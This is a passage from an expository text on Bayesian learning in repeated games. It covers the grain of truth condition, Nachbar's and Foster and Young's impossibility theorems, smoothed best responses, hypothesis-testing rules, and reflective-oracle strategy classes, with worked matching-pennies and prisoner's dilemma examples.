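A best response to a prior remains a best response to the updated belief after every history that the player thought possible. So once the forecasts are accurate, each player is doing nearly the best he can against what he correctly expects to happen. However, his beliefs about what would follow moves that nobody makes are never tested, so they may be wrong.

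Suppose two players with discount factor δ = 0.9 repeat the prisoner's dilemma of the second section, where mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection 1 and lone defection 4. Both cooperate unconditionally, but each assigns only probability 0.1 to the other doing so. Each assigns the remaining 0.9 to the other playing grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever. Cooperating earns 3. Defecting would earn 4 against an unconditional cooperator but 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 against grim trigger, so its expected payoff is 1.57. Both players therefore cooperate forever, and neither learns that he could have defected without being punished. Their strategies are not a Nash equilibrium, but they produce the same play as a pair of grim triggers, which is a Nash equilibrium.

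Kalai and Lehrer's proof makes this substitution in the general case. It keeps the actual course of play and replaces the opponent's reaction to each deviation with the reaction the deviating player expected. The altered strategies form an approximate equilibrium with nearly the same play as the original ones.

This is an equilibrium of the repeated game, and the encyclopedia entry *Belief Learning* points out that it need not consist of repeating an equilibrium of the single round. Repeated games between patient players usually have a very large range of equilibria, so the theorem often predicts little about what the players will do. Matching pennies is an exception, because the only equilibrium of the repeated game has both players flipping fair coins in every round. Players who met all the assumptions would therefore have to end up randomising almost evenly.

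### A prisoner's dilemma in which the condition holds

Kalai and Lehrer's example uses a family of trigger strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates for t rounds or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The value of t can be 0, any positive whole number or infinity, and infinity gives grim trigger. Each player believes that the opponent uses one of these strategies and gives all of them positive probability.

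A best response to such a belief is a trigger strategy. Once anyone has defected, the opponent will defect for good, so the player should too. Before that, he only has to decide when to defect first. Each player's actual strategy is therefore one that the other considered possible, whatever the exact probabilities, so both priors have a grain of truth.

Suppose each player gives grim trigger probability 1/2, t = 0 probability 1/4, t = 1 probability 1/8, and so on. With δ = 0.9, both choose grim trigger, and after ten rounds of cooperation each is 99.9 per cent sure that the other chose it too. With more pessimistic priors, one of them defects at some point and both defect from the next round on. They reach equilibrium play in both cases.

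The example works because every strategy in the family punishes the first defection forever. A player who thought his opponent might forgive could want to defect once and then return to cooperation. That plan isn't in the family, so the opponent would have given it no weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls finding a large class of strategies that avoids this problem the "grain of truth problem", and notes that the classes known before its solution covered only toy examples such as this one.

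### Matching pennies with a little doubt

Nachbar gives an example in which a natural set of strategies fails. Each player in repeated matching pennies believes that the other either flips a fair coin every round, always shows heads, or always shows tails, and gives each possibility some weight. If both flipped coins, both priors would have a grain of truth and play would be in equilibrium from the start, but flipping coins is not a best response to these beliefs.

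Suppose player 1 is 98 per cent sure that player 2 flips a fair coin and gives each of the other two strategies a probability of 1 per cent. If player 2 shows heads in the first round, the probability that he always does so rises to 2 per cent, and player 1's forecast of heads rises to 0.51. Heads now earns player 1 an expected 0.02 and tails loses the same amount, so he should show heads for certain. He would be indifferent only if he had been certain that player 2 was flipping a fair coin.

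One best response for player 1 is to see what player 2 shows first and show the same side in every later round. One best response for player 2 is to show the opposite of player 1's first action in every later round. If both show heads in the first round, player 1 keeps showing heads and player 2 switches to tails, so player 1 loses every round after the first. He has seen one head and then only tails, which rules out "always heads" and "always tails", so he is certain that player 2 is flipping a fair coin and that his losses are bad luck. The other three openings also leave one player losing forever and wrongly certain that the opponent is flipping a fair coin.

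Each player uses a strategy that waits for the first round and then commits, but neither gave any weight to strategies of this kind. They could add such strategies to their lists, but the best responses to the longer lists would be even more complicated.

### Nachbar's theorem

Nachbar proved that this difficulty is general. No belief enables a player to learn to predict every opponent, because for any forecasting rule there is a strategy that always takes the action to which the rule assigns the lower probability, as the program D did in the first section. Learning is possible only within some restricted set of strategies for each player. Nachbar's 1997 theorem concerns four conditions on these sets, and *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 2005) generalised it.

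Learnability requires that if both players use strategies from their sets, each player's forecasts of the next action become accurate, except perhaps in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero.

The diversity condition excludes strategy sets tailored to produce an equilibrium. For any pure strategy in player 1's set and any rule that translates his actions into actions of player 2, such as "heads becomes tails", player 2's set must contain a pure strategy that plays the translation of player 1's action in almost every round when the two strategies play each other. Nachbar justifies this by treating a strategy as a black box. Relabelling its outputs takes no extra ingenuity, so a cautious player who considers one version possible should consider the other possible too. The 1997 paper used a stronger condition, neutrality, which also barred the sets from depending on the payoffs.

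A set of strategies satisfies purity if there is a fixed positive number ξ such that, for every mixed strategy in the set, the set also contains a pure strategy that only picks actions to which the mixed strategy gives a probability greater than ξ. For example, if a set contains the strategy of flipping a fair coin, it must also contain a strategy that flips no coins. The reasoning is that randomising makes a strategy more complicated, so a player who expects a mixed strategy should also expect a simpler version of it.

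Consistency requires that each player's set contain a best response to his own belief, or at least an ε-best response for every ε above 0. The ε-best response must remain ε-best after every history the player thinks possible. Otherwise a strategy could count as approximately optimal even if it did badly late in the game or in situations the player thought unlikely.

Sets of strategies defined by a common limit on complexity satisfy diversity and purity. Examples are all strategies that depend only on the last k rounds, all strategies that a finite automaton can play, and all computable strategies. According to the theorem, no beliefs and sets satisfy all four conditions in a large class of repeated games. The class includes matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors, the Battle of the Sexes and many coordination games, however patient the players are. If the players are impatient enough, the class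 includes every game in which neither player has a weakly dominant action, that is, an action at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. The prisoner's dilemma is outside the class because defecting is weakly dominant.

The proof for matching pennies starts with any pure strategy s in player 1's set. Since s is a fixed function of the past, which both players can see, there is a strategy s′ for player 2 that always shows the opposite of what s is about to show. By diversity, player 2's set contains a strategy that does this in almost every round, and we can take it to be s′. If s met s′, player 1 would lose every round. By learnability, he would at some point be at least 90 per cent sure of losing the next ten rounds if he kept to s. With δ = 0.9, those ten rounds carry about 65 per cent of the remaining weight. Even if he expected to win every later round, his expected payoff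 would be at most 0.65 × (−0.8) + 0.35 × 1 = −0.17, and he could get 0 by flipping a fair coin.

So s is not optimal after that history, and because the history is possible under player 1's prior, s is not a best response to that prior. This holds even if player 2 never plays s′. Player 1 only needs to be able to learn to predict s′ if player 2 plays it, because a player with such a prior would not have chosen s. The same argument applies to every pure strategy in the set, so none of them is a best response.

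### Coins and small errors do not help

Allowing mixed strategies doesn't solve the problem. A player who flips a fair coin can't be beaten on average, but avoiding losses is not the same as best responding. As in a single round, a mixed strategy is a best response only if the pure strategies it mixes are too. By purity, one of these is in the set, and the proof has just shown that no pure strategy in the set is a best response, so the mixed strategy isn't one either.

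In matching pennies, the set that contains only the fair coin satisfies learnability and consistency if each player is certain that the other uses it. But this set violates purity, and giving the players those beliefs assumes the equilibrium that learning was supposed to explain. Wyeth and colleagues describe a much larger class that also avoids the contradiction by violating purity, because its deterministic best responses may lie outside the class.

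Nachbar's 1997 paper left it largely open whether players could succeed by both randomising and settling for approximate best responses. The later paper closes this gap. Suppose a mixed strategy is always within ε of the best, and it picks some action with a probability above ξ. That action can cost at most ε/ξ compared with the best one, or the mixture as a whole would lose more than ε. A pure strategy that always takes such actions can lose this much again in each round, so with discounting its total loss is at most

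(ε/ξ)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = ε/((1 − δ)ξ).

If ε is small, the pure strategy would then be nearly optimal too, but the proof shows that s falls short of the best by a fixed amount. In matching pennies where players win or lose 1 per round, with δ = 0.9 and ξ just under 1/2, the argument excludes every ε below 0.05. The excluded range shrinks as δ approaches 1, and the argument does not rule out patient players with an ε above that range.

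### Beliefs about computable strategies

If both players use computable strategies, each can hold a prior that gives every possible opponent strategy positive weight, because each strategy has a finite program and so there are only countably many. A player with such a prior learns to predict any computable opponent. But the set of computable strategies also satisfies diversity and purity, so by Nachbar's theorem no computable strategy is a best response to such a prior in matching pennies, or even an ε-best response when ε is small.

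As the second section explained, no program can list all the computable strategies, so players that are programs must start from beliefs that leave some out. Each player can then compute an ε-best response, but if the sets of strategies they do consider are diverse and learnable, that response will be one the opponent left out.

The same mismatch appears at every level of complexity. According to *Belief Learning*, if each player believes that the other remembers only the last k rounds, best responding requires a memory of more than k rounds. In a simpler case, each player is certain that the other chooses with the same probabilities every round. Nachbar compares this to each player being sure that he is the more sophisticated of the two, though they cannot both be right.

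The theorem still allows play to settle down. In fictitious play, a learning rule from 1951, each player best responds to the frequencies of his opponent's past actions, as though these came from a coin with an unknown fixed bias. Neither player behaves like such a coin, so consistency fails. In matching pennies the forecasts still tend to 1/2, and both sides come up equally often in the long run. But the players typically don't randomise, and their actions follow patterns that an outsider could detect.

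### Learning only what optimal players would do

In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) argues that Nachbar's learnability condition is too strong because it requires a player to be able to predict every strategy in the opponent's set, including absurd ones. Suppose two players get 1 each if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. In this game, the strategy s′ that defeats player 1's strategy s always chooses a different action from player 1. This harms player 2 as much as player 1, so a player 2 who foresaw this would stop. Norman therefore requires only that the players learn to predict the play that results when both use their approximate best responses. He proves that this weaker condition, together with consistency, is enough for play to approach that of an ε-Nash equilibrium.

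The weaker condition is compatible with diverse sets in many coordination games. In one of Norman's examples, both players know that strategies depend on at most the last κ rounds, and each has a uniform prior over all such strategies. If κ is large enough, the set contains approximate best responses that put increasing weight on a simple rule of randomising until both players choose the same action and then staying coordinated. The players coordinate in this way with probability 1, and they learn to predict it. Their predictions would be wrong on a path where they mismatched for ever, but their strategies give that path probability 0. The players need to know a limit on memory, because without one an opponent could start behaving in a new way after any length of time.

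Norman shows that players can learn in these games, not that they always will. He constructs the approximate best responses in his example, and other strategies may be about as good given the same beliefs. Still, the players' priors are ordinary and have not been adjusted to favour coordination, unlike those in the prisoner's dilemma example with trigger strategies.

The objection to s′ does not hold in matching pennies, where a player 2 who always shows the opposite of player 1's choice wins every round. Norman finds that the conflict persists in games where a player who commits to an action, and meets a best response to it, gets less than the opponent could otherwise hold him to. In matching pennies, he gets −1 if he commits but can secure 0 by mixing. In the Battle of the Sexes, player 1 gets 2 if he commits to a and player 2 responds with a, whereas an opponent trying to hurt him could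 hold him to 2/3. The conflict therefore persists in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors but not in the Battle of the Sexes.

For these games, Norman proves the conflict only when the players are sufficiently impatient. For the whole class that includes matching pennies and the Battle of the Sexes, he also proves it for any degree of patience if all the approximately optimal strategies in the sets give every action positive probability after every history. Equilibria in which players must keep mixing all their actions therefore remain the difficult case, which he notes is consistent with an earlier impossibility result by Foster and Young for players who know only their own payoffs.

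## Matching pennies with privately known payoffs

Nachbar's theorem depends on which strategies the players consider possible. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved a similar result that places no restriction on the players' beliefs or on how they learn. The players need not be programs, and their forecasts may follow any function of past play, even an uncomputable one, so a halting oracle would not help them. The obstacle to prediction is that neither player knows the other's payoffs exactly.

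If two players play matching pennies for a dollar and care only about the money, both can work out the equilibrium, so they do not face this obstacle. Foster and Young replace the dollar with snacks.

| | B: heads | B: tails |
|---|---|---|
| A: heads | B buys A an ice cream cone | A buys B a coke |
| A: tails | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milkshake |

A still wants to match and B still wants to differ, but neither knows how much the other likes ice cream or chips. They play once a day, their tastes never change, and each sees what the other shows.

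### An exact tie has probability zero

Suppose first that both players care only about today's prize. For ten days B has alternated between tails and heads, ending with heads, so A predicts and shows tails. But if B also predicts well, she expects tails from A and shows heads, so A's prediction fails. As with the two programs in the first section, no pair of definite actions lets both players predict correctly and best respond. At least one of them must intend to randomise, and the other must forecast roughly the right probabilities.

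B randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her. Suppose that after these ten days she forecasts that A will show heads with probability 0.127. If she shows heads, she has to buy a cone with probability 0.127 and gets chips with probability 0.873. If she shows tails, she gets a coke with probability 0.127 and has to buy a milkshake with probability 0.873. The two are equally good only if her utility gap between getting a coke and buying a cone is 0.873/0.127, or about 6.87, times her utility gap between getting chips and buying a milkshake.

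If B's tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that they fit this exact ratio is zero. She cannot choose a forecast to suit her tastes, because they contain no information about A. Her forecast can depend only on both players' past moves. Ten days of play have 4¹⁰ possible histories, about a million, so she has at most about a million possible forecasts for day eleven, each requiring its own exact ratio for her to randomise. The histories of all lengths are countable, and so are the corresponding ratios, so the probability that her tastes fit any of them is still zero. With probability 1, B never randomises, and the same is true of A.

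The resulting errors are large. In ordinary matching pennies, players win or lose 1. If each payoff is shifted by a random amount of at most 0.05 in either direction, each player's best response switches at a forecast between 0.475 and 0.525. Whoever loses a round must then have given a probability of at least 0.475 to the side the opponent was certain not to show. In every round, one player's forecast is therefore off by at least 0.475, close to the error of 1/2 that the program D forces on a computable predictor.

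James Jordan was the first to use this kind of argument, showing in 1993 that short-sighted players cannot learn to play mixed equilibria, whatever their beliefs. In a mixed equilibrium, A would have to show heads exactly as often as makes B indifferent between heads and tails. But A does not know B's payoffs, so B has no reason to expect him to do this.

### The theorem and its conditions

Foster and Young's theorem starts from any finite two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives each action a positive probability. Before the first round, independent random amounts, drawn from a continuous distribution between −λ/2 and λ/2, shift each payoff once. Both players know the distribution, but each sees only his own payoffs. They repeat the game for ever and observe all actions. They may have any discount factors below 1, and after every history each chooses a strategy that is exactly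 optimal given his forecasts.

A player learns to predict if the mean squared error of his forecasts tends to zero with probability 1. The error in a round is the difference between the probabilities he forecasts and those with which the opponent intends to act, so this is strategy prediction. A player can make occasional mistakes and still learn to predict. For example, if his forecast is off by 0.5 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, but is otherwise correct, his mean squared error is below 0.003 after 1,024 rounds and tends to zero as play continues.

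According to the theorem, if λ is small enough, then for all payoffs outside a set of probability zero, at least one player never learns to predict. Play also fails to approach a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, even if one ignores a share of rounds that shrinks to zero. Both conclusions hold with probability 1. If the random shifts are normally distributed, and so have no upper or lower limit, a version of the theorem covers every finite game. In that version the players fail with positive probability, because the shifts may turn the game into one like matching pennies.

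The theorem fixes the forecasting rules before the payoffs. For any one game, some pair of rules works, because each player could forecast the other's equilibrium probabilities from the start. But that pair would fail for almost all other payoffs, and the players cannot know in advance which pair they need.

The result depends on the continuous range of payoffs. Young (2007), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, points out that it can fail if the players know the payoffs come from a finite or countable set, because they can then tailor their forecasts to the possible opponents. Suppose B has one of three possible tastes, each with its own strategy, and A gives all three strategies positive probability. Then A's prior has a grain of truth whichever taste B has, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. With a continuum of tastes, A can't give each one positive probability.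 This matters for players who are programs, because there are only countably many computable payoffs. The next section describes a class of strategies that relies on a similar countability.

### Patient players

Jordan's argument covers only players who ignore the future. Patient players might avoid randomising by taking turns. If A won on odd days and B on even days, and each punished any departure from this pattern, both could predict the next day's actions.

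Foster and Young's proof first rules out such arrangements. In matching pennies with slightly shifted payoffs, suppose both players forecast accurately over a long stretch of rounds. Each can secure about 0 by flipping a fair coin in every round, and their payoffs add up to about 0, so neither can expect much more than 0. If A were almost certain to show heads in the next round, B would foresee it and could win that round, then flip coins from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, that win is worth about 0.1 to her, which is more than she expects to get if λ is small. Since her strategy is already optimal, A can't be almost certain to show heads. The same argument applies to tails and to B's choices, so both players must randomise in every round of the stretch.

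The second part of the proof shows that they almost never do. A patient player's payoffs also affect how he will play later, so indifference no longer reduces to a single linear equation like B's. But if player 1 randomises throughout the next m rounds, he must be indifferent between showing heads in all of them and showing tails in all of them, then continuing optimally. Suppose both of his payoffs from heads rise by the same amount w. The heads plan gains w in each of the m rounds, and either plan gains at most w in each later round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first seven rounds carry 52 per cent of the total weight, so if m is at least seven, the later rounds cannot cancel the heads plan's gain. Its advantage over the tails plan therefore increases strictly with w, and at most one value of w makes him indifferent. A draw from a continuous distribution equals that value with probability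 zero.

By the same argument, play does not stay close to equilibrium. When λ is small, every equilibrium of the repeated game gives each action at least a fixed positive probability in every round. Players who stayed close to an equilibrium would therefore have to randomise throughout long stretches, which, as shown above, has probability zero.

### Frequencies that only an outsider sees

In a single round, small private differences in payoffs can replace deliberate randomization. An observer who only counts heads and tails may still find the frequencies of a mixed equilibrium. This is the idea behind the purification theorem, which Harsanyi (1973) proved in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*.

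In the uneven matching pennies game of the third section, Row shows heads half the time in equilibrium and Column a quarter of the time. Suppose each player also gets a private bonus for showing heads, which is equally likely to be any amount between −0.05 and 0.05. In equilibrium, Column now shows heads if the bonus is above about 0.025 and tails otherwise, and Row does the same with a cutoff of about −0.001. Neither player randomizes, and each is indifferent only when the bonus is exactly at the cutoff. With these cutoffs, Column shows heads about 25.1 per cent of the time and Row about 51.2 per cent, and these figures tend to 25 and 50 as the range of the bonus shrinks.

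This gives another explanation of why an indifferent player should mix in the right proportions. Column strictly prefers one side, but Row doesn't know which, so Row can only forecast a probability for each.

In a repeated game, this explanation needs fresh bonuses in every round. If Column drew one bonus at the start and kept it, a few rounds of play could reveal which side Column preferred, and Row would respond. Foster and Young's players keep the same payoffs throughout the game, so the explanation does not apply to them.

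Foster and Young consider beliefs that correctly average over all the opponents whose payoffs are compatible with past play. Jordan showed that these averages approach equilibrium, but even these averages can be wrong about the actual opponent. If half of the possible versions of B would now show heads for certain and the other half tails, a forecast of 1/2 is correct for the group but off by 1/2 for the B who is actually playing.

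### Choosing almost the best action

The theorem needs both private payoffs and exact optimisation. Young considers the first condition more important because it is realistic. A player can at best know that an opponent's payoffs lie in some range, while there is little or no evidence that people optimise exactly. The natural way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is therefore to relax exact optimisation.

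A smoothed best response gives every action a positive probability, which rises continuously with that action's advantage over the others. One common version sets the odds of heads to tails at e^(d/θ), where d is the expected advantage of heads and θ is a small positive number. Suppose θ = 0.1 and player 1 in matching pennies forecasts heads with probability 0.51. He expects heads to be better by 0.04, so he shows heads with probability about 0.6. A best responder would always show heads and earn 0.016 more on average. For any forecast, the smoothed rule's expected payoff is at most about 0.028 a round below the best response's.

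With this rule, accurate forecasts no longer require an exact tie. Suppose both players use it and player 1 gets an extra 0.02 whenever he shows heads. If player 1 forecasts that player 2 will show heads with probability 0.495, heads is better for him by only 0.0002, and he shows it with probability 0.5005. If player 2 forecasts 0.5005, she shows heads with probability 0.495. Both forecasts are correct (up to rounding), although neither player is indifferent. Because the responses vary continuously, a fixed-point theorem guarantees a pair of correct forecasts for every set of payoffs. With exact best responses, the argument required payoffs that have probability zero.

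The random element can also be in the players' beliefs. In *Learning with Hazy Beliefs*, this element is small, and the players are rational and predict well. In any finite game, they learn with probability 1 to play arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. A player whose forecast fluctuates slightly around the point of indifference sometimes shows heads and sometimes tails. An opponent who cannot see the fluctuations can predict only how often the player will show each.

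### Testing a hypothesis about the opponent

The players still have to find forecasts that fit each other without knowing each other's payoffs. In 2003 Foster and Young proposed a rule modelled on statistical tests. Young describes it in four steps:

1. The player picks a hypothesis at random, with every hypothesis equally likely. It states fixed probabilities with which the opponent will act in all future rounds.
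2. He plays a smoothed best response to his current hypothesis.
3. In each round he starts a test with probability 1/s, where s is a large whole number.
4. Once a test has started, he records the opponent's actions for s rounds. If their frequencies differ from the hypothesis by more than a tolerance τ, he returns to step 1. Otherwise he keeps the hypothesis and returns to step 2.

The rule works in every finite game. However small ε is, a long enough test and a tight enough tolerance keep the players in an ε-equilibrium of the single-round game for at least a share 1 − ε of all rounds.

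In ordinary matching pennies, take θ = 0.1, τ = 0.1 and s = 10,000. Suppose both players pick hypotheses within 0.005 of the correct value, 1/2. Their smoothed responses then give heads a probability within 0.05 of 1/2, so each hypothesis is off by at most 0.055. A test over 10,000 rounds has a chance of less than 10⁻¹⁷ of rejecting such a hypothesis by mistake. The pair is therefore likely to last for a very large number of tests, during which neither player could gain much more than 0.1 a round by changing strategy.

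Pairs of hypotheses that fit each other badly fail their tests much sooner, and then at least one player guesses again. The players therefore spend far more time near equilibrium than searching. But searching through the possible hypotheses is very slow even in this tiny game, because two independent guesses both fall within 0.005 of 1/2 only once in 10,000 attempts, and each test takes 10,000 rounds. The search becomes slower with more actions or players.

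Each player needs to know only his own payoffs and what the others have done. An ordinary program with a source of coin flips could follow the rule, rounding its hypotheses and probabilities to a fixed number of digits. It would use the coin flips to choose actions that an opponent cannot predict and to abandon a failed hypothesis without falling into a cycle of guesses.

However, the players never settle permanently. With fixed s and τ, a correct hypothesis will eventually fail a test by chance, and the search will begin again. If the players instead slowly increase s and reduce τ as the game goes on, their behaviour converges in probability to the set of Nash equilibria, meaning that the chance that they are far from equilibrium in round t tends to zero as t grows. They may still leave equilibrium infinitely often, but increasingly rarely.

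*Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) studies players who hold beliefs about each other, play smoothed best responses and occasionally test their beliefs. When a game has several equilibria, the one that prevails in the long run depends on how strongly each player's payoffs affect his exploration.

### Bayesian players who stop searching

A player who follows the four steps is short-sighted and assumes that his opponent will never change, which holds only between the opponent's own rejections. Noguchi (2015), in *Bayesian Learning, Smooth Approximate Optimal Behavior, and Convergence to ε‐Nash Equilibrium*, obtained a stronger result for Bayesian players who discount the future. For every ε above 0, he constructs one set of prior beliefs that works for every finite game with slightly perturbed payoffs and every discount factor below 1. With these beliefs, play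 converges with probability 1 to an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

As in Foster and Young's theorem, the players choose their beliefs before knowing the payoffs, but the conclusion is the opposite because these players optimise differently from those in the theorem. Each player maximises his expected payoff plus a small term that rewards mixing, so he always gives every action at least some fixed positive probability and comes within a small amount of the best possible payoff.

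An earlier draft, *Bayesian Learning with Bounded Rationality* (Noguchi, 2006), explains how the beliefs work. Any rule that turns past play into forecasts corresponds to some prior belief, so a Bayesian player can make the same forecasts as a player who tests hypotheses. Noguchi's hypotheses allow the opponent's probabilities to depend on past play. Each hypothesis sorts the possible histories into a finite number of classes, for example by what both players did in the last round, and assigns the opponent a set of probabilities for each class. The player compares these with the frequencies of the opponent's actions in each class, and moves to finer classifications as the game goes on.

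The Bayesian player picks his next hypothesis by watching his opponents for a fixed number of rounds and using their actions to select it. He can't flip private coins, as players do in Foster and Young's rule, because his forecast depends only on his prior and on past play. Since the opponents give every action a positive probability, any sequence of actions may occur in those rounds, so he may arrive at any hypothesis on his current list.

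A patient player who knows that he may soon change his forecasts may act differently now because of it. Noguchi's players therefore switch gradually, giving the new hypothesis a little more weight in each round of a transition period. As these periods become longer, the coming change affects their present choices less and less.

The tests also become stricter and use larger samples, quickly enough that with probability 1 only finitely many rejections are mistakes. Noguchi shows that if rejections never stopped, the players would keep reaching near-equilibrium hypotheses, which they could reject only by mistake. Since mistaken rejections are finite in number, all rejections must eventually stop. The hypotheses that remain must forecast the opponents' actual strategies to within ε, because otherwise a later test would reject them. The four-step rule lacks this permanent convergence.

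The draft also shows that, for any given prior, one of Noguchi's priors approximately learns to predict every strategy the given prior can learn to predict. This is consistent with Nachbar's theorem, because a player may be able to learn the opponent's actual strategy while playing his own, but not while playing some other strategy he might have used.

Noguchi concludes that Foster and Young's impossibility result depends on perfect rationality. His players permanently give up exact optimisation and reach only an approximate equilibrium, whose ε they must fix when they choose their beliefs.

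## A class of strategies that contains its own best responses

Noguchi's players reach equilibrium by giving up exact optimisation. Leike and colleagues, and Wyeth and colleagues in a fuller treatment, keep exact best responses but give the players a reflective oracle. They solve the grain of truth problem for a large set of strategies. A player who believes that his opponents use strategies from this set has a best response that is also in the set.

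Enlarging a small set of strategies step by step does not produce a set that contains its own best responses, because each strategy a player adds to his list changes his beliefs and may give him a best response that the other player has not considered. The set of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each strategy a positive probability. A set with one equilibrium strategy for each player also contains its own best responses, but it leaves the players nothing to learn.

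### From a list of programs to a best response

The construction starts with programs that read the history of play and print an action, 1 or 0. They may flip coins and query the oracle. Each is a finite text, so a program can list them all as T₁, T₂, T₃, …. The list includes programs that run for ever on some histories, because no program can separate them from the rest. This is why, in the second section, no program could list exactly the computable strategies.

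The oracle solves this problem by treating each program that may not halt as if it printed 1 with some definite probability q and 0 otherwise, as in the third section. Another program can find q to any precision by querying the oracle repeatedly.

That program can also print 1 with probability q. It flips coins to produce the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1, while calculating q more and more precisely. It prints 1 once the random number is clearly below q, and 0 once it is clearly above. The random number equals q with probability zero, so the program halts with probability 1. Every program on the list therefore defines a complete strategy. A program that always halts keeps the strategy it already had, so the list covers every computable strategy.

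The player's belief is a mixture of these strategies. One simple choice gives strategy k a prior weight of 2⁻ᵏ, so the weights add up to 1. After each round the player updates the weights by Bayes's rule, and his forecast is the weighted average of the strategies' forecasts. A program with the oracle can calculate this average to any precision, because the strategies far down the list have very little combined weight. The forecasting rule is therefore a strategy on the list.

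Wyeth and colleagues call this member of the set dominant because it assigns every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other member assigns it. The fraction is 2⁻ᵏ for strategy number k, so by the bound in the fifth section, the player's total expected forecasting error against that strategy is at most k ln 2, or about 6.9 for the tenth strategy.

Ordinary programs don't have such a rule. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction also averages over programs that may not halt, but its forecasts are in general only limit-computable. As Kusum explains, no oracle with deterministic answers solves this problem, because the best forecasts for programs that use the oracle require a stronger oracle.

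Solomonoff's weights are an attractive prior because they favour short programs, but they are harder to use. A program can approximate them only from below, and they add up to less than 1. To make a forecast, the program would have to divide by a total that it can also approximate only from below. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this with a program Q that obtains its own text by Kleene's theorem. Q's output probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the oracle completes Q by filling the gap. Q uses the oracle to get the probability that this completed version gives to the history so far, and divides by that instead. The completed Q gives every history at least the weighted sum of the probabilities that the listed strategies give it, so it is dominant too.

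The last step is to find a best response to this belief. With discounting, a player can calculate the value of each action to any precision by planning far enough ahead, as in the second section. This identifies the better of two actions unless they are worth exactly the same, which no finite precision can establish. The player therefore leaves the choice to the oracle, using a comparison program like those in the third section. The procedure is a program with access to the oracle, so this exact best response is already on the list.

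### Players who know the game

The first convergence result concerns the repeated games of Kalai and Lehrer. Each player forecasts each opponent with the dominant rule and plays the best response just described. All these strategies are on the list, so every prior has a grain of truth. By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, the players therefore eventually play approximately as in an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

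In matching pennies, the players must therefore end up randomising almost evenly, although each only asks the oracle which action is better and gets a random answer only when the two are exactly tied. In the fifth section, a player was 98 per cent sure that his opponent was flipping a fair coin, but seeing a single head broke the tie, and he then showed heads for certain. Here the player's hypotheses include his opponent's actual program, and the oracle's answers affect what that program does.

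Suppose both players care only about the current round, and each is 90 per cent sure of the other's actual program. Player 1's other hypotheses together give heads a probability of 0.51. If player 2's program shows heads with probability h, player 1's forecast of heads is 0.9h + 0.1 × 0.51, which equals 1/2 when h is about 0.499. If h were any higher, player 1 would show heads for certain, and player 2 would expect this and show tails, making h equal to 0. If h were any lower, player 1 would show tails and player 2 would show heads, making h equal to 1. The oracle must therefore answer player 2's query so that h is exactly the value that makes player 1 indifferent.

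If player 1 gave player 2's program a probability of only 0.01, no value of h could bring his forecast down to 1/2, and he would show heads for certain. The players may therefore choose definite actions early in the game, but they mix more evenly as they learn about each other.

Leike and colleagues had already claimed that Bayesian players would converge in this way, as an immediate consequence of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. According to Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, that paper gave no proof and did not construct the set of strategies that the theorem requires. Leike and colleagues also said that all players must know that the others are Bayesian, which is unnecessary. Wyeth and colleagues supply the construction and the proof, and extend the oracle to programs with more than two possible outputs.

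### Players who do not know the game

The second result, which Leike and colleagues stated first, applies to players who don't know the game, or even that other players exist. In each round, a player acts and receives an observation and a payoff. His hypotheses are programs that describe his whole environment, including the game and the other players. The oracle completes these programs too. If the game is computable and the other players use the same oracle, the true environment is among his hypotheses.

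In this setting, a grain of truth does not guarantee that Bayesian players reach equilibrium. Leike and colleagues give an example in repeated matching pennies, where winning a round pays 1 and losing pays 0. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and player 2 always shows heads, so player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and player 2 wins one third. Either could win every round by changing strategy, but each believes that any departure from the routine will very probably bring a payoff of 0 in every round afterward.

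If player 2 gives this belief a probability of 0.9, she expects at most 0.1 a round from departing from her routine, less than the 1/3 she gets now. As long as she keeps to the routine, the belief makes the same predictions as the truth, so she never sees evidence against it. A player who knows he is playing repeated matching pennies cannot make this mistake, because he knows the payoff of every combination of actions.

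Thompson sampling makes players test such beliefs. The player draws one hypothesis at random according to his current beliefs and plays the best strategy for it. He draws again once only a small fraction of the discounted weight remains. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, 22 rounds leave less than 10 per cent. The fraction required for a new draw shrinks as the game goes on, so the stretches between draws get longer. In the example, player 2 would sooner or later draw a hypothesis without the permanent punishment, depart from her routine and discover that the punishment does not follow.

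If all players use Thompson sampling, then for every computable game and every ε above 0, the probability that a player's strategy is an ε-best response to the others' actual strategies tends to 1. This covers far more games than the result for Bayesian players, but the convergence is weaker, because a player may still make large mistakes infinitely often, as long as they become rarer. The players also don't optimise exactly, since they act for long stretches on hypotheses they may doubt. And the guarantee only concerns future payoffs, so if an experiment ruins a player so badly that his actions no longer affect his payoffs, anything he does afterwards counts as a best response.

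This method requires the prior weights to add up to 1, since otherwise the player would sometimes fail to draw any hypothesis. Wyeth and colleagues therefore find that the shortfall in Solomonoff's weights matters here, though Leike and colleagues had treated it as a technicality. Completing the average forecast, as Q does, doesn't help, because the player needs the weight of each hypothesis.

### How the set avoids the impossibility theorems

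Nachbar's theorem implies that the set violates at least one of his four conditions in matching pennies. The set satisfies learnability because it has a dominant member, diversity because any computable change to a strategy in the set produces another strategy in the set, and consistency because it contains its own best responses. It violates purity, which requires that for every randomising strategy in the set, there is also a deterministic strategy in the set that only takes actions to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed positive probability.

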